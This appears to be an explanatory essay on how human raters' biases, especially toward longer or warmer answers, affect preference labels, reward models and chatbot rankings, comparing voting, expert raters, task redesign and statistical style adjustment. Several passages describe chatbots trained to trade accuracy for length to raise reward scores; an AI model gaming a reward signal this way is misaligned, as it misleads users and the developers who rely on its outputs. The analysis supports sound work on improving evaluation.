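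Researchers could distinguish mistakes from differences in standards by telling raters what they had missed. Suppose 60% of laypeople and 20% of physicians choose a warm medical answer that contains a dangerous error. Researchers then explain the error to the laypeople and let them choose again. If 25% still choose that answer, missed information accounts for 35 points of the original 40-point gap, and the other 5 may reflect what laypeople want from an answer. If 60% still choose it, they value warmth more than the physicians do, or they don't believe the correction.

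Some raters would switch merely because a researcher had criticised their choice. A second group of laypeople should therefore receive an equally firm correction about something trivial, such as a misspelled drug name. Only switching beyond that group's rate would be evidence that the first group had missed something important. The researchers should also write a plain version of the warm answer with the same error. If laypeople miss the error more often in the warm version and physicians miss it equally often in both, the warm tone has misled the laypeople, and medical knowledge is a likely reason it did not mislead the physicians.

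## What changing the raters achieves compared with changing the task

A developer who worries that raters reward padding can hire better raters, buy more labels from the same ones, redesign the task or correct the results afterwards. Which option is worth the money depends on how often padding misleads each rater, because a majority vote can be more or less accurate than a single rater.

### When more votes help

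The table shows how often a majority vote picks the worse answer when a superficial cue favours it, as when a long answer with a serious error is paired with a short correct one. The error rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that raters vote independently.

| Each rater's error rate | One rater | Three raters | Nine raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 10% | 2% |
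| 40% | 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |

If each crowdworker errs 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine errs 27% of the time, slightly less than one expert who errs 30% of the time. A majority vote of three such experts errs 22% of the time. If each crowdworker errs 60% of the time, the majority of nine errs 73% of the time. More crowd labels therefore help only when the cue misleads fewer than half the raters.

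A small improvement in the raters matters most when their error rate is near 50%. Lowering each rater's error rate from 55% to 45% lowers the error rate of a nine-person majority from 62% to 38%.

Voting can increase errors on some pairs even when the average error rate is below 50%. Suppose raters err 20% of the time on half the pairs and 60% on the other half. Taking the majority of nine votes nearly eliminates errors on the first half but increases them on the second. The overall error rate is 38%, hardly better than the 40% for a single rater.

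Wu and Aji's experiment suggests that real error rates can be above or below 50%. Its ratings imply how often a flawed answer of about 100 words would beat a correct one of about 50 words, counting a tie as half a win.

| Flaw in the long answer | Crowd | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| About three major factual errors | 58% | 31% |
| About three minor factual errors | 59% | 49% |
| One minor factual error | 65% | 65% |

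Replacing the crowd with graduates would turn a wrong majority into a right one when the errors are major. With one minor error, usually an invented name or a wrong number, the graduates would favour the long answer as often as the crowd, and extra votes from either group would only strengthen that preference. The preference may be reasonable, since twice as much advice can outweigh one wrong number. The graduates' percentages are rough because they made only 200 comparisons.

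### What the same money buys

Wu and Aji kept their sample of graduates small because graduates cost more than crowdworkers, but they don't give the price. Other studies allow an estimate. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, paid crowdworkers $12 an hour to compare AI responses. The average comparison of two written responses took 79 seconds, or about 26 cents of work. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, or about $4 of work at $125 an hour. One lawyer's judgement therefore costs about the same as 15 crowd labels, before platform fees and recruitment.

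If each crowdworker errs 40% of the time, a majority vote of 15 errs 21% of the time and is better value than one lawyer who errs 30% of the time. The two options are equally good when each crowdworker errs about 43% of the time. If each crowdworker errs 60% of the time, the majority vote errs 79% of the time, and the lawyer is much better.

A developer could instead pay the same crowdworkers to take three times as long. The same money would buy three hurried votes, and their majority would be wrong 35% of the time if each vote is wrong 40% of the time. A slower rater must be wrong less often than that to be worth the cost. In the essay experiment about contaminated water, tripling the time raised the share of correct relevance ratings by about eight percentage points. An equal gain here would lower the error rate from 40% to 32%, just enough to justify the slower rating.

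Broukhim and colleagues estimate that written responses need three or four raters for moderate reliability, and that even nine fall slightly short of the study's threshold for good reliability. Reliability here means that a new panel would probably give similar scores, which could still be wrong.

### What reaches the trained model

A majority vote can also exaggerate a bias before training begins. If 60% of raters prefer the worse answer, a reward model that fits their individual votes scores that answer 0.4 higher than the better one. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict of each nine-person panel, the gap rises to 1.0.

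When the developer then trains a chatbot to score highly, even a small cue weight can matter. If padding doesn't lower an answer's quality, any positive weight on length rewards it. With better raters, the chatbot can give up less quality for length and still gain in score. In Wu and Aji's experiment, both groups' choices would teach a chatbot to write longer answers, but only the crowd's would reward longer answers even when they contained major errors.

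Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the training pairs. The experiment measured the reward margin, which is how far the recorded winner's score exceeds the loser's on average. The margin halved at 16.3% wrong labels in a model with 86 million parameters and at 32.6% in one with 2 billion. The claim that one-sixth to one-third of labels must be corrupt before the reward signal halves comes from these results.

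A reward model can have smaller margins without being worse. Randomly swapping labels can shrink every margin without changing which response scores higher, as noise does in the two-weight model. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points. A developer who monitors only accuracy could overlook the problem, although the halved margin may overstate the damage.

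Which labels are wrong matters more. Swapping a random 30% of the labels made the smaller model disagree with the uncorrupted version on about 20% of test pairs. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, disagreement rose to 40%. A superficial cue also changes choices mostly on close pairs, so its effect may resemble that of the second swap, but unlike Wu's swaps, the cue always pushes choices in the same direction.

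In Wu's other experiment, participants failed to notice 91% of 200 secret swaps of their choices. This does not show that 91% of labels are wrong, because participants had already chosen before the swap. The reason they wrote still fitted their original choice in 34.5% of the swaps, and clearly fitted the substitute in only 21%. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is better evidence that labels are unstable, although some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste.

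### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer might prefer to identify unreliable raters and drop their labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using raters' preferences. If filtering changes so many verdicts, choosing the right raters could matter a great deal.

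The details support a smaller effect than the reported 18.6%. The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 crowdworkers rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority verdict on whether it was harmful, with the cutoff at 50 out of 100. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts (11%), and drawing from the less consistent half reversed 11. The 18.6% figure matches only the sum of the two, 28 of 150, so it appears to also include the effect of removing the consistent raters.

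The 13 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by only 6.6 points, about half as much. The prompts were also unusually easy to reverse, because Li, Mire and their team aimed for 64% of them to fall in the middle three of 11 levels of harm.

The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a rater's scores varied within a topic with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. A rater who gives every prompt about weapons the same high score seems more consistent by this measure than one who distinguishes a history question from a request for instructions, although the second may be reading more carefully. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings.

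More direct evidence comes from people who scored the same exchange more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of the items to detect inconsistent raters. In their example, the repeats would add $250 to the $5,000 budget of a project that pays 50 cents per label. Neither education nor the other personal traits they examined predicted inconsistency well, so a repeat test would be more useful than hiring by those traits.

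Repeating items exposes raters who answer inconsistently, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass the test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

### Changing what raters see and do

Balancing left-right order is the easiest change to make to the task. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Model A, the first of the two, won 49.94% of the votes, so position gave it no advantage overall, though individual voters may still have favoured one side.

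Assigning sides at random turns a position bias into noise, but the noise still lowers accuracy. Suppose one answer is better by one unit and a rater gives both quality and position a weight of 1. She picks the better answer 88% of the time when it is on her favoured side and 50% of the time when it is on the other. Her average is 69%, compared with 73% if she ignored position. Random item order, time limits and caps on session length also leave the raters unchanged, but none of them separates an answer's length from the answer itself.

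Wu and Aji asked raters for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. When GPT-4 gave a single overall judgement, it rated a long answer with about three minor errors above a short correct one, by 1206 to 1096. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answer higher, by 1158 to 993. Crowdworkers did not improve significantly, and still rated the long flawed answer higher on accuracy, by 1036 to 963. A separate question about accuracy can stop a rater from letting detail outweigh an error she has noticed, but it does little if she has not checked the facts.

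Asking raters for evidence might make them check their judgements. In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues paid crowdworkers five cents per judgement to decide whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their answer. Single judgements were right 80% of the time with the excerpt and 65% without it. With five judgements per page, accuracy was 92% with the excerpt and 86% without it.

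The gain with five judgements is the safer estimate, because the 65% accuracy for single judgements is hard to reconcile with the 86% for five. If five independent votes were each right 65% of the time, the majority would be right only about 76% of the time. McDonnell and colleagues also found that having a second person see the first rater's label and excerpt raised accuracy to 85%, almost as high as five ordinary votes.

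Among workers who completed at least 20 tasks, copying an excerpt was slower at first but took no extra time once they had practice. This result excludes people who left earlier, possibly because they found the excerpts tedious. The study did not vary a superficial cue, so some of the benefit may come from discouraging careless clicking. For AI responses, requiring an excerpt would probably be more useful than requiring a general reason, because a rater who must quote the sentence that makes one answer wrong has to find it first. Wu's participants could justify an answer they had rejected with "Good response. I like it".

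Broukhim and colleagues randomly assigned 106 people to either read or hear AI responses to the same 100 prompts, which gave about nine usable ratings of each response in each format. Readers could see the length of a response at once, but listeners had to play each recording in full.

The same increase in response length was associated with ratings 4.92 points higher in text and 3.52 points higher in audio. The difference between formats was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The team did not vary length separately from quality, so listening may have made raters less impressed by length itself or made useful detail harder to remember.

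The response that raters preferred on average was the same in text and audio for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Agreement rose when the team counted only clear preferences, so noise on close pairs probably explains part of the mismatch. Even so, a developer can't assume that audio ratings are just text ratings with the length bias removed. Audio comparisons also took 136 seconds on average, which raises the cost of each comparison from 26 cents to 45. In both formats, people favoured the response they encountered second.

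### Correcting the results afterwards

Public rankings of AI models often leave both the raters and the task alone and adjust for style statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method that LMSYS (2024), the organisation then behind that ranking, introduced. They add differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

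```
P(A wins) = s(strength of A - strength of B + g·style difference)
length difference = (length of A - length of B) / (length of A + length of B)
```

Each style feature has its own weight, g, which measures how strongly a difference in that feature is associated with winning. The ranking uses only the models' estimated strengths. The length difference is divided by total length, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500. Of the features tested, length had the strongest association with winning. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

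The practice has spread. The adjusted version has been the default view on the original site since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a newer ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for how long a response takes to load.

These adjustments can change a ranking a great deal even when each feature has a small effect, because a model with a consistent style gains or loses a little in nearly every comparison. In the French data, a typical difference in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 52.6%. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and features of the language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

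The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose raters have no length bias and a quality weight of 2, and each extra unit of length brings a quarter of a unit of useful content. If the formula omits quality, it gives length a weight of 0.5, and the adjustment removes credit that longer answers deserve. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this limitation. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with external benchmarks and did not find that the adjusted ones measured capability better, so they recommend publishing both versions.

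Developers could use the same adjustment when they train a reward model, by estimating a weight for length and leaving it out of the final score. They could also correct the labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a test of this on two sets of human comparisons, in which the 20–25% of labels that conflicted with a model's predictions were reversed and new models were trained on the original and the altered labels. The models trained on the altered labels did better on both datasets, beating the starting model in 55.7% and 60.2% of comparisons. This suggests that correction can work without new raters. But if the model used to find errors has learned to score padded answers higher, it will reverse sound labels in favour of longer answers.

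### Paying for knowledge or removing the cue

One argument for paying for slower or more expert raters is that a correction cannot reveal an error that no rater noticed. But experts are expensive and may like long answers too, which is a reason to change the task or the statistics instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends length-controlled evaluation for verbosity, and fact-checking or expert labels when raters prefer fluent wrong answers.

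The two-weight model shows how much each remedy could contribute. Suppose, again for illustration, that a cue favours the worse answer and has a weight of 0.8 for everyone, and that quality has a weight of 0.4 for crowdworkers and 1.65 for experts. The experts' quality weight is about four times as high, similar to the difference in Wu and Aji's ratings for major errors. The table shows how often each choice is wrong.

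| Who decides | Cue present | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 60% | 40% |
| Majority of nine crowdworkers | 73% | 27% |
| One expert | 30% | 16% |

Removing the cue lowers each crowdworker's error rate and makes voting useful again. Nine crowdworkers then do slightly better than one expert who still sees the cue. A developer could remove formatting cues by showing both answers as plain text, provided the formatting isn't part of the quality being judged. Length is harder to remove without changing the content.

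If crowdworkers cannot recognise the error, their quality weight is zero. Removing the cue then leaves them guessing, and they are wrong half the time however many of them vote. An obscure medical mistake may be such a case. Only someone with the relevant knowledge, or a reliable way to check the facts, can recognise it.

A developer can find out which change would help more by giving crowdworkers a few hundred pairs of answers with planted errors, varying the answers' length independently of the errors. Experts could confirm that the errors matter without labeling the whole dataset. If the crowdworkers usually find the errors in plain answers of equal length but miss them in padded ones, changing the task is the better choice. If they miss them in both, the developer needs to give raters more time to check or find more knowledgeable ones.

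Broukhim and colleagues suggest another way to save money, using AI ratings to decide how many people should judge each pair of responses. People agreed more when the AI ratings of the two responses differed widely, so two raters could often replace three, saving about a third of the cost on those pairs. A developer should first check that the AI ratings are not biased towards length, because if they are, the pairs with the most padding could receive the fewest human checks.
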